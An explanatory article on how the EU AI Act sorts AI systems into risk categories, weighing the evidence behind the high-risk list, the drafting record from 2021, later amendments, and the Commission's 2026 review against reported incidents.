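# Risk categories in AI regulation and the evidence behind them

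## What a risk category is and what could support it

A risk category in AI regulation is a group of AI systems or uses that a law treats alike because lawmakers judged them about equally dangerous. The best-known categories are in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. The Act bans some uses of AI, attaches heavy duties to others, requires a notice or label for a few more, and leaves the rest alone. The evidence for the boundaries between categories varies. There are thousands of press reports of harm for some, only laboratory work for others, and no data for a few, which rest on a conviction that nobody should treat people that way.

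### From risk to category

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The relevant harms are to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial.

Risk in this sense comes in degrees, but most duties either apply or don't, such as registering a system or keeping logs. A legal category uses a fixed list or a threshold to determine which systems these duties apply to, much as a speed limit sets the speed at which fines start even though the danger rises smoothly. Companies can then look up most of their obligations in advance, but some systems near the boundary will have duties that don't match their risk.

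Lawmakers thus do most of the risk assessment beforehand and in the abstract. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026), the Commission has offered no specific method for calculating risk, either in its 2021 impact assessment or in its later guidelines. Companies also do some of the assessment, because a provider whose system falls under a listed high-risk use may take it out of the category by showing that it poses no significant risk in practice.

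### The four tiers and the separate rules for models

The Act has four tiers for AI systems, plus a chapter on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many tasks. The examples below come mostly from the European Commission's *AI Act* overview and *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Category | Example | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | Emotion recognition in the workplace | Ban, with exceptions for medical and safety uses | 2 February 2025 |
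| High-risk system, by use (Annex III) | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Risk management, logs, human oversight, registration | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk system, by product type (Annex I) | Safety component of a surgical robot | Risk management, logs, human oversight | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties only | Chatbot | Users must learn that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 |
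| Minimal or no risk | Spam filter | None | – |
| General-purpose model (outside the tiers) | OpenAI's GPT models | Duties on the model's developer, with more for the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |

The Commission counts nine prohibited practices. The ban on the ninth, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. At the other end of the risk scale are systems that face no requirements, which the Commission estimated at 85% of AI systems when it drafted the law. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, puts computer games, product suggestions and spam filters near that end in its *Risk levels*. Gasiola and colleagues count three risk levels rather than four, because they don't regard the transparency duties as a separate level.

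The Act sorts most systems by intended purpose, the use for which a provider supplies them. This works for CV-sorting software but badly for a large language model, which can write a CV, rank a pile of them or answer questions about viruses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, summarises the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Lawmakers called large-scale dangers from the most capable models "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a set threshold. The Act addresses rare catastrophes mainly in its chapter on general-purpose models.

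The high-risk dates in the table are new. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them by sixteen months. The Annex I duties start a year later than first planned. Lawmakers said the delays were needed mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. The standards bodies had by then missed two deadlines, and they published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing. Nobody can yet observe whether the high-risk duties reduce harm, so any evidence for those categories has to come from elsewhere.

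### Five kinds of support

A lawmaker can defend a risk category with recorded incidents, controlled experiments, capability tests, expert judgement, or a judgement about rights and values. Most categories rely on more than one of these.

Recorded incidents are the most direct evidence. An incident database is a public collection of reports of AI systems causing harm, drawn mostly from the news. It can establish that a harm happens, and often how. It can't give a rate, because nobody counts the uses that caused no harm, and its sample is unrepresentative. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the way into a database as a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as the cause, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the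 database's scope. Losses at these filters compound. In a hypothetical example, a harm with a 90% chance of passing each filter would reach the database 53% of the time, while one with a 50% chance at each would reach it less than 2% of the time.

Incident reports are more likely to capture sudden, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking victims than slow ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the example of dependency, which builds up gradually and rarely produces an event that anyone could report. One product can also generate many reports, so the number of reports is not the number of separate failures. Many reported incidents are good evidence that a problem exists, but having few is weak evidence that it doesn't.

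Controlled experiments can provide evidence about harms that have not happened yet. Researchers can test whether a chatbot helps novices plan a laboratory procedure by giving it to half of them, giving the other half a search engine, and scoring everyone's plans. The difference in scores is the uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the AI system than without it. Because the researchers control who gets the chatbot, they can attribute the difference to it, which is seldom possible with news reports. But the results may not carry over to real life, because volunteers working on a safe stand-in task lack a criminal's motive and time, and a result for last year's model may not hold for this year's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international scientific assessment, calls the evidence uneven, partly for this reason. It finds robust empirical evidence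 of harm from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future capabilities it has to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

In a capability test, testers give a model a fixed set of tasks, such as finding the flaw in a program, and score its answers without involving a human user. They can easily repeat the test for every new model. A high score shows that the model is technically capable of a dangerous step, but not whether anyone would take that step or whether another obstacle, such as getting hold of materials, would stop them. A low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability, since better instructions or extra tools may raise the score.

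Where other evidence is missing, experts can estimate the probability of even an unprecedented event, but their estimates are very hard to check. A weather forecaster learns by evening whether it rained, whereas testing an estimate that some catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year would take centuries. Agreement among experts may only mean that they have all read the same papers.

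A judgement about rights or values needs no frequency data, and the EU's bans rest largely on such judgements. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the Act's lists, describes the banned practices as ones that violate fundamental rights and EU values "by their inherent nature". On this view, an employer who scans workers' faces for signs of emotion wrongs them even if nobody documents a dismissal that followed. Regulators can therefore use such judgements where data are missing, but a count of incidents can't refute them or settle disagreements about the values behind them. These judgements also don't help a regulator with a small staff find out which of two violations is more common.

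The rules for extending Annex III mix these kinds of support. The Commission may add a use only if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already there. Because new uses are compared with the existing list, any weakness in the evidence behind that list carries over to later additions. Recorded harm counts but isn't required. The criteria in *Article 7*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the clause on amendments, also include "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm, which reports or documented allegations can demonstrate.

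### Expected harm

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. The result is the expected harm, the average over a very long run of years. Where several events are possible, one adds up the products:

Expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of event E in a given year and s(E) is its severity.

Suppose that scams using cloned voices cost 10,000 people €500 each, every year. The expected harm is €5 million a year, and there is little doubt about it. Suppose also that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would cost €10 billion if it happened. Its expected harm depends on a probability that nobody knows. (All these figures are invented.)

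| Assumed yearly chance of the grid attack | Expected harm per year | Compared with the scams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | €100 million | 20 times as large |
| 1 in 1,000 | €10 million | Twice as large |
| 1 in 2,000 | €5 million | Equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | €1 million | One fifth |

An attack ranks above the scams only if its probability is more than one in 2,000. Two regulators could agree on all the facts about the scams and on the damage an attack would do, but rank the two problems differently because one puts the probability of an attack at one in 1,000 and the other at one in 10,000.

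The formula has other weaknesses. It doesn't specify what the probability refers to. A one in ten million chance of harm per conversation sounds negligible, but over a billion conversations a year it amounts to about a hundred cases. Gasiola and colleagues worry that companies will choose whichever figure makes their product look safer, which they call "risk hacking". The formula also needs a unit of harm, and euros suit fraud losses but are a poor measure of harm to freedom of expression. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission concluded that it could not put a monetary value on the Act's effects on fundamental rights.

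Multiplying severity by probability can also make an extreme but very unlikely harm look minor. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act avoids this by considering severity first and probability second. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions, but it doesn't depend on how often the technology harms anyone. Annex III likewise starts from uses with severe potential effects, and only afterwards can a provider argue that its own system is unlikely to cause them. Gasiola and colleagues infer this order from the Act's structure, since the text doesn't state it as a rule. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 52*, from the Act's preamble, names severity and probability together. Considering severity first also only postpones the question of probability, because many imaginable disasters are severe and a regulator still has to choose among them.

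### The rule of three

Experience might seem the obvious way to settle the probability. For rare events it settles very little, and a short calculation shows how little.

Suppose disasters of some kind occur at random, at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then e^(−rn). After n years without a disaster, statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would have made that record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives r = ln(20)/n, and since ln(20) is about 2.996, the upper bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

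Chatbots built on large language models have been in mass use for about four years. If no disaster of a given kind has happened in that time, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 0.75 a year (3 divided by 4 years). The true rate could still be one in ten per year or one in 100,000. Lowering the bound to one in 2,000, where the ranking in the example flips, would take 6,000 years without such a disaster.

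Gasiola and colleagues point out that putting the probability at zero because nothing has happened would reward companies for collecting little data. The Bayesian alternative is to start with an estimate and update it. If an analyst starts with one in 1,000 per year, with a wide (exponential) spread of uncertainty around it, four years without an event lower the estimate only to one in 1,004. The result still depends almost entirely on the starting estimate, which comes from expert judgement.

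The rule of three also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for AI because models grow more capable each year and more people use them, while defenders also improve. If the rate is changing, four years without an event limit only the average rate over those years, not the rate in the fifth. A lack of known events is also evidence only if someone would have noticed one, and data theft, unlike a blackout, can stay hidden for years.

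## How the EU drew up its high-risk list

The European Commission was already short of data on harm when it drafted the high-risk list in 2020 and 2021. It explained its reasoning in the *Impact Assessment* (SWD(2021) 84), a comparison of policy options that it published with the proposed Act on 21 April 2021.

### From risky sectors to risky uses

In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission suggested a two-part test. An AI application would be high-risk if it belonged to a risky sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and if its specific use was also risky. Hospital appointment software would meet only the first part, since its errors seldom injure anyone. The Commission also named a few uses that would count as high-risk in any sector, including recruitment.

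The European Commission dropped the sector test after the public consultation. Only 449 of the 1,215 respondents answered the question about the definition. Although 59% supported it, 74 of the 408 longer position papers called it unclear or in need of improvement. The Commission decided that whole sectors were a poor guide to risk, since a court may use harmless document-management software and a dangerous system may be used in a sector considered low-risk.

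The Commission also considered a law that would set general criteria and leave each company to assess its own product. It conceded that this might catch high-risk uses that its own list would miss. But it chose a fixed list, written by lawmakers, because under general criteria companies would have to spend money finding out whether the law applied to them, and might still not be sure.

For AI inside regulated products, the Commission relied on earlier lawmakers' judgements about risk. Where a product safety law requires an outside body to check a product before sale, as with many medical devices, an AI safety component of that product is high-risk. The Commission argued that such a law already presupposes a risk assessment. It named 19 product laws on this basis, covering products from toys to aircraft, and gave no separate evidence about AI in each. The adopted Article 6(1), reproduced in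 *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the high-risk rules, keeps the same test.

The Act classes AI in products such as cars and aircraft as high-risk, but under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply to it. These products have their own approval systems, so lawmakers are meant to write the AI requirements into those systems later.

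No earlier law had classified the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, so the Commission had to make its own case for calling them high-risk.

### The screening

The European Commission started with 132 use cases from the final draft of ISO/IEC TR 24030, a technical report by two international standards bodies. Each use case describes an AI application, such as a system for marking exams or approving loans. The Commission added the uses that the European Parliament had called high-risk in an October 2020 resolution and those that respondents had named in the consultation. It also drew on court cases, academic literature, reports by campaign groups and a trial of ethics guidelines involving more than 350 organisations.

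The consultation was a weak guide to danger because it measured concern among people who chose to take part, and the counts were small. When asked to name high-risk uses in their own words, respondents most often named autonomous weapons and defence, with at least 41 mentions, followed by remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, with 34. Employment had 21 mentions and predictive policing had 18.

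The Commission then applied ten criteria to this pool. The right-hand column below shows what it wrote about employment, including recruitment. A dash means that it didn't list the criterion as especially relevant to that use.

| Criterion | Commission's finding for employment |
|---|---|
| Extent of use, now or soon | Growing use in the EU |
| Harm already caused, or "significant concerns" that it will occur | Probable bias in past hiring data, opacity, case law on unlawful use |
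| Severity of the harm | Potentially very severe for careers, income and rights |
| Potential to affect many people or whole groups | – |
| Possibility of more than one kind of harm | – |
| People's dependence on the outcome, such as whether they can opt out | – |
| Vulnerability towards whoever uses the system | High, for workers facing employers |
| Reversibility of the outcome | – |
| Availability of legal remedies | Insufficient |
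| Protection under existing EU law | Insufficient |

Only the second criterion is about recorded harm, and a use can also meet it by raising significant concerns. The first two criteria are the only ones mainly about the likelihood of harm. Most of the others concern how severe the harm would be, how exposed the affected people are and whether the law already protects them. This fits Gasiola and colleagues' reading that the finished Act puts severity before probability. None of the ten criteria covers the system's benefits.

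The Commission called the criteria "indicative". It gave them no weights and published no scores, so nobody can recalculate the result. It also didn't list the use cases that nearly qualified. It explained all its rejections in one sentence, saying that the use cases either caused no relevant harm or that it did not estimate the probability or severity of the harm as high. Readers can check the evidence for the use cases on the list, but they can't compare it with the evidence for those that nearly qualified.

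### How much evidence there was

In section 5.4.2 of the impact assessment, the European Commission wrote that legal challenges and individual breaches of rights were increasing, but that "robust and representative evidence" of harm was scarce. It blamed a lack of data and of any system for monitoring AI. One page earlier, it had said the high-risk uses had "demonstrated" high risks.

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's consultants (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) found "strong evidence" that certain uses of AI can significantly affect every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They reported that more than half of the member states already used AI for predictive policing and law enforcement, and that bias and discrimination were perhaps the most widely documented risks. They also concluded that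 the risks depend heavily on context and on the specific use, which supports listing uses rather than technologies or sectors.

A court ruling against one welfare system is strong evidence that such systems can violate rights, but very weak evidence of how often they do, or whether they do so more often than exam-marking software. Ranking uses by risk requires knowing how often each one violates rights, and the Commission had little information about that.

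Annex 5.4 of the impact assessment presents the evidence for individual uses in a table with nine rows, each giving a use or group of uses, the potential harms, the most relevant criteria and the sources. In seven of the nine, the Commission noted some "indication of harm", but the supporting material varied widely. For education, it included errors that Ireland's education department had found in the grades it calculated for school leavers in 2020. For courts, the Commission cited only "increased possibilities" for use by European judges, and two of its main sources were American: a Wisconsin case about a risk score used in sentencing and an investigation of such scores by the news organisation ProPublica.

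The other two rows, emergency dispatch and essential infrastructure such as water and electricity networks, have no indication of harm. For dispatch, the Commission cited a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and an ISO/IEC use case about earthquake simulation. For infrastructure, it cited an opinion by a German advisory commission and four ISO/IEC use cases, three of them about traffic or power management. In all, 11 of the 132 use cases appear in the table as sources. A description of a traffic-light system is evidence that someone has built or planned one, which is relevant to the first criterion, but it isn't evidence that the system hurts people.

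Leaving these two uses off the list would still be hard to defend. If dispatch software sends an ambulance to the wrong patient first, someone may die, and that is clear without a large sample of incidents. But the case for listing them rests on the severity of the possible harm, and the source column makes that case look more empirical than it is.

### Recruitment, from evidence to listing

Recruitment had better support than most uses on the list. The white paper named it as high-risk in February 2020, Parliament named it in October, and it came up in the consultation. In its description of the problem, the European Commission wrote that AI was increasingly important in hiring, mostly through software bought from specialist firms, and that it could unfairly filter out candidates at several stages in a discriminatory way.

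The impact assessment explains how hiring software can discriminate without anyone intending it. A developer who wants to predict which applicants will do well needs records of past performance, which the employer has only for people it hired. If its managers used to pass over good candidates from some group, the software has few examples of people from that group succeeding and may keep rejecting them.

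Annex 5.4 cites six sources for employment:

- Experiments from 2015 in which Datta and colleagues used simulated web users to study online advertising. Google showed the simulated men more adverts promising high-paid jobs than the simulated women.
- A 2019 complaint by a US campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, about HireVue, which sells software for assessing video interviews.
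- A news report of a ruling by a court in Bologna on 31 December 2020 that Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking its riders was discriminatory.
- A 2020 academic analysis of automated hiring systems from a British perspective.
- A 2018 review of hiring algorithms by Upturn, a US non-profit organisation.
- An ISO/IEC use case about a recommendation engine called VTrain.

A plausible mechanism, a controlled experiment on a related system and a court ruling are enough to establish that the concern is reasonable. But none of the six sources gives the share of applicants whom software wrongly rejects, and no source of these kinds could. The complaint is an allegation, the Deliveroo ruling concerned people who already worked for the company, and the experiment concerned adverts.

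The listed employment use covers advertising vacancies, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, as well as promotion, dismissal, task allocation and the monitoring of workers. Evidence of harm in one of these activities supports listing the others only to the extent that the harms share a cause, such as biased historical data or workers' weak position. The Commission judged that they did, and the final Act kept nearly the same list.

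The white paper had already put recruitment in the top category, so the screening confirmed an earlier choice. That choice may have been right, but the 132 use cases and ten criteria are a poor description of how recruitment first got onto the list.

### What the Commission left out

Parliament's list was longer than the Commission's. The European Commission explained several omissions in a footnote:

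| Use named by Parliament | Reason for omission in 2021 | Position in the Act adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading | Detailed financial rules already applied | Not listed |
| Autonomous military systems | Outside the scope of the proposal | Outside the scope of the Act |
| Elections and political campaigns | Two other proposals, on online services and electronic privacy, would cover them | Listed, for systems meant to influence votes |
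| Brokering, taxation and emissions control | Existing law was sufficient, and there was not enough evidence of harm caused by AI | Not listed |

In the last row, the Commission treated insufficient evidence as a reason to leave a use out, though it left open adding the use in a later amendment. It also had no indication of harm for emergency dispatch, but it listed that use. Severity may explain the difference, since a badly ranked emergency call is more likely to kill someone than a badly calculated tax bill, and the adequacy of existing law may also play a part. Without scores or weights, it's impossible to tell how much the missing evidence counted in either case.

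The Commission also had to decide whether to ban a use or list it as high-risk. More than 60 non-governmental organisations had asked it to ban uses including predictive policing, AI in border control and AI to allocate social security benefits. The Commission preferred to permit these under conditions, arguing that such systems could be useful and might reduce discrimination by officials.

### The Scrutiny Board

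The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer of impact assessments, received a first draft of the impact assessment on 18 November 2020 and rejected it a month later. Both of its opinions are in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). In the negative opinion, the Board asked for a "clear definition and substantiation" of the list of high-risk systems. It also asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks in a technology that the Commission had described as complex, changeable and unpredictable.

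The Commission resubmitted the draft in late February 2021. In its published reply to the Board, it pointed to "a new Annex 5.4 supported with evidence". The table that justifies the list therefore dates from the two months after the Board's negative opinion. The sources confirm this in one case, because the table cites the Bologna court's ruling on Deliveroo, which came thirteen days after the opinion. The Commission had a list first and assembled the published justification afterwards, so the table can't be read as a record of how the Commission reached its conclusions. The Commission may well have known most of the sources already, since its consultants had been reviewing the literature, and a late write-up can describe an honest earlier judgement.

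The Board's second opinion, dated 22 March 2021, was positive. The Board noted "significant improvements" and raised no further objection to the list. Its remaining complaint was about how costs were calculated, especially for small companies.

A summary attached to that opinion lists the law's costs and benefits. By its estimates, meeting the requirements would cost a company €6,000–7,000 per application, checking compliance another €3,000–7,500, and human oversight €5,000–8,000 a year. The benefit of fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights is marked "Not quantifiable", which a note defines as impossible to calculate, with the economic value of avoiding rights violations as its example. Higher trust in AI and faster uptake are marked "not directly quantifiable", meaning that estimating them would take far more data or many assumptions.

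So the Board approved the proposal without any estimate of how much harm the high-risk rules would prevent. The definition of "not quantifiable" is about money, but the entry also covers safety, and regulators routinely estimate numbers of injuries and deaths. The Commission could in principle have estimated how many people unsafe AI was injuring, or how many applicants software was wrongly rejecting, without putting a monetary value on either. It didn't because it lacked enough data, as it had admitted elsewhere.

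### How many systems would be high-risk

The European Commission forecast that no more than 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It reached this figure by reasoning that high-risk status would depend on "exceptional circumstances", not by classifying a sample of applications. It also noted that lawmakers had not yet settled the list.

The Commission's cost estimate depended on the forecast that 5–15% of AI systems would have to comply. The Commission started with €65 billion, the upper estimate of EU investment in AI in 2025, and assumed that compliance would add 4–5% to the cost of a system. If every system had to comply, the total would be about €3 billion. For 5–15% of systems, it would be €150–450 million, which the Commission rounded to €100–500 million.

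In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, applied the proposed rules to 106 AI systems used in business functions such as marketing, accounting and human resources. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't tell for the remaining 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample was therefore between 18% and 58%.

The finding that 18% of the 106 systems were high-risk doesn't by itself refute the forecast. Even if the systems had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about seven percentage points either way, so the true figure could be below 15%. They weren't a random sample, and the study predates the exemption that lawmakers later added for minor tasks. It is more damaging that people who had studied the proposal closely couldn't classify 40% of the systems, because the Commission had chosen a fixed list over self-assessment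 so that companies would know whether their systems were high-risk.

If all the unclear systems were high-risk, the Commission's method would give a cost of about €1.7 billion (58% of €3 billion). This figure is rough because a share of systems is not the same as a share of spending, but it shows how much the estimate depended on an assumption the Commission had not tested.

### What the legislators changed

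Parliament and the member states' governments then negotiated over the proposal for about three years, keeping its approach but changing the list. An early draft by the Council of the EU (2021), which represents the governments, added digital infrastructure. The adopted Annex III also includes setting prices for life and health insurance, watching students for cheating during tests, and emotion recognition where the Act doesn't ban it. Lawmakers also banned crime predictions about individuals that rest solely on profiling or personality traits, a use the proposal had classed as high-risk.

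Elections are the clearest reversal. The Commission left them out in 2021 because the planned Digital Services Act would deal with them. That law passed in 2022, which strengthened the case for leaving them out, but legislators listed elections anyway. Annex 5.4 has no row for elections, insurance pricing or the monitoring of tests, so lawmakers must have added all three for reasons other than the Commission's original screening.

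The largest change was Article 6(3), the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. To qualify, a system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into types.
- It improves something a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the language of a letter.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing the human judgement.
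- It does preparatory work, such as translating documents for someone who will assess them.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, stays high-risk whatever its task. A tool that converts CVs into a standard format might therefore be exempt, while one that ranks the applicants would not be. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, but has to document its reasoning before selling it. This brought back a limited form of the self-assessment that the Commission had rejected in 2021, along with some of the uncertainty. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not, and a draft followed in 2026.

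Article 7, which covers changes to the list, keeps most of the ten criteria, including the one about significant concerns. Legislators added considerations that the Commission's original criteria had left out, including how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, and the size and likelihood of its benefits. The Commission can remove a use from the list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it doesn't reduce overall protection.

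The Act sets a different standard for changing the exemption in Article 6(3). The Commission may add or alter a condition only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems do not pose a significant risk, and it needs evidence of the same quality to delete one. Documented allegations can help add a new use to the list, but they are not enough to create a new ground for exemption. This arrangement suits a lawmaker who worries more about missing a danger than about overregulating. It also makes the list harder to correct if it covered too much at the start, which matters because it was drawn up with so little data.

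### The dispute over evidence

The legal scholar Martin Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, that important parts of the AI Act don't follow this approach. He objects that the Act pays too little attention to benefits. Software that wrongly rejects some job applicants may still make fewer such mistakes than a manager would, and counting only the software's errors misses this benefit. He also argues that the Act has little empirical basis and that its fixed categories burden some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. He thinks the Commission can fix much of this through guidelines and amendments.

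Ljupcho Grozdanovski and Jérôme De Cooman go further in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, arguing that the Commission defined the risks of AI by the rights it wanted to protect and relied little on empirical knowledge of actual harm. On this view, "risk" in the Act is partly a legal judgement expressed in the language of measurement. The drafting record gives their argument considerable support. The criteria had no weights, the evidence table was written after the Board's rejection, and two of the listed uses had no indication of harm.

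The European Commission's defenders can answer that violations of rights are harder to notice and compare than accidents such as car crashes. An applicant whom software rejects because of her ethnicity usually doesn't know the reason, and may not know that software was involved. The Commission made this point in 2021, adding that victims would struggle to establish the facts for a discrimination complaint and that courts and authorities often lacked the statistics to detect a pattern. Companies also had no duty to record how their systems reached decisions, so regulators couldn't count on getting better data by waiting.

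Another argument, which underlies the Act's bans, is that a violation is wrong however rare it is. Assigning a monetary value to that wrong would imply that it is permissible if the system is profitable enough.

These replies explain why the benefits table has no euro figures and why a low number of complaints proves little, but not why one use is on the list and another isn't, since rights are at stake in taxation too. The argument that harm is hidden applies to every opaque system, including the large majority that the Commission left alone. It is a good reason to require record-keeping, but a much weaker basis for predicting which uses will prove most harmful.

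The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether Annex III needs changing, and the 2026 review was the first to compare the list with a large collection of reported incidents. The logs that high-risk systems must keep should eventually provide better data, but only about uses already on the list, not about harmful uses that the Commission overlooked in 2021.

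## The Commission's 2026 check against reported incidents

The European Commission adopted its first annual review of the prohibited practices and Annex III, COM(2026) 234, on 20 May 2026. It compared the two lists with 3,791 incidents reported in the news and consulted the member states and the public. It raised one gap with the legislators, concerning AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. It proposed no change to Annex III.

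### What the review covered

The European Commission checked only part of the Act against recorded harm. It looked at individual uses within Annex III's eight areas but not at the areas themselves, which it doesn't have to review until August 2028. It also left out AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules on systemic risk were outside the review too, because they cover general-purpose models, which are on neither the Annex III list nor the list of regulated products.

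Any proposal to extend the lists also had to meet legal conditions. A practice can be added to the bans only if it undermines EU values or fundamental rights, the current bans don't cover it, and other EU laws don't adequately deal with it. The Commission wrote that Article 7 requires new Annex III uses to pose a "demonstrable and comparable" risk, and that novelty or public concern isn't enough. That sounds a little stricter than Article 7, which also accepts documented allegations.

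### Governments and the public

The European Commission consulted the member states in May and June 2025 through the AI Board, where their representatives meet. Most of the states present saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many took the same view of Annex III, seven of them in writing. They thought it was too early to change either, because the bans had applied for only a few months, nobody was enforcing them yet, and the high-risk duties hadn't started.

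A public consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025 drew 547 replies. Companies sent 150, associations 93, civil society groups 56 and consumer organisations 5. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% wanted more uses listed as high-risk or questioned whether whole areas were missing. The Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as content with the lists, which weakens its statement that a substantial number of respondents found Annex III adequate.

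Lack of evidence was a recurring reason for turning proposals down:

| Proposal | Commission's reason for not acting |
|---|---|
| Treat software for independent, self-taught learning as high-risk | "Limited empirical evidence" of a high risk, and no known incidents |
| Treat systems for granting driving, firearms or explosives licences as high-risk | "Scant evidence" that they qualify |
| Ban emotion recognition in migration, where it is now high-risk | No empirical evidence that the high-risk duties are too weak |

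Nobody could have supplied the evidence missing from the last row. No high-risk duties are in force, so there has been no chance to see whether they protect migrants.

The Commission also applied a stricter standard to new uses than it had applied to the original list, which included emergency dispatch and essential infrastructure without any indication of harm. A reasonable argument for the stricter standard is that changing the list before it took effect would have wasted some of the work companies were already doing to prepare for it. But this is an argument for keeping the list stable, and it would apply even if the evidence for a new use were as good as the evidence for the old ones.

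### Where the incidents came from

The incidents came from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, launched in 2023. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains the process. A commercial service called Event Registry scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models made by OpenAI then classify the AI-related events as incidents, hazards or irrelevant. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard is one in which it plausibly could have. Another language model compares each new entry with the most similar existing ones and merges any that match. The OECD doesn't verify what the articles say.

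The OECD introduced this process in November 2024, ten months into the seventeen-month period the Commission studied. Before then it used an older machine-learning model. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, 89% of the cases this model flagged in a trial were real incidents, and it found 90% of the real incidents. But the trial set contained 245 real incidents and only 94 false ones, whereas very few items in the daily news are AI incidents, so the error rate in use could have been quite different. The OECD has been relabelling the older entries with the new method, but some of the Commission's data may still have come from the old model.

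Some researchers are wary of the monitor. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents and excludes the monitor because software selects its entries and it defines incidents more broadly than other databases do. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses the monitor, but keeps only entries that involved actual harm and merges duplicates. That left 6,129 incidents over more than ten years. The Commission's 3,791 entries cover seventeen months, which suggests that its raw total included many hazards and repeats, although news coverage of AI has also grown a lot.

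### Six groups of incidents

The European Commission sorted the incidents, reported between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025, into six groups. The counts below are calculated from the shares it gave. It gave no shares for the transparency cases or the hypothetical risks, so the table combines them as the remainder.

| Group | Share of all incidents | Rough count |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Under 1,900 |
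| Product rules (Annex I) | About 10% | 380 |
| Transparency duties, and purely hypothetical risks | Slightly more than 10% | 400 |
| Prohibited practices and similar ones | About 20% | 760 |
| Annex III areas | About 10% | 380 |

The Commission closely examined only the incidents in the last two rows, about 1,140 or 30% of the total. It gave only approximate figures because the monitor's short summaries often lack the details needed to apply the Act's definitions. If "around 30%" could mean anything between 25% and 35%, the number of incidents is between 950 and 1,330.

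The incidents outside the Act included privacy violations, copyright disputes and military uses of AI. Those under the product rules mainly involved medical devices and self-driving cars. The Commission set hypothetical risks aside because it wanted to study harm that had occurred or was reasonably likely to. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found that the monitor marked 25% of its entries as future threats in August 2024. The table leaves less than half that share for hypothetical risks, which is puzzling. Many may have been counted as outside the Act instead. A warning about military AI, for example, fits both groups.

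Only some of the roughly 760 incidents in the fourth row involved banned uses, such as emotion recognition at work. Others were reported in too little detail to tell. A "considerable number" involved practices that the bans didn't clearly cover but that seemed harmful enough to consider, mainly sexual deepfakes and AI-assisted scams.

A substantial share of the roughly 380 incidents in Annex III areas probably involved uses already on the list, such as facial recognition by police, software for scanning CVs, and an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefit for fraud. Some others seemed less serious, such as those involving cameras that detect traffic offences. The main gap was political disinformation, mostly deepfakes. It falls under the area of democratic processes, but no listed use clearly covers it. The Commission decided to monitor it and to clarify in guidelines how far the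 existing entry on influencing elections applies.

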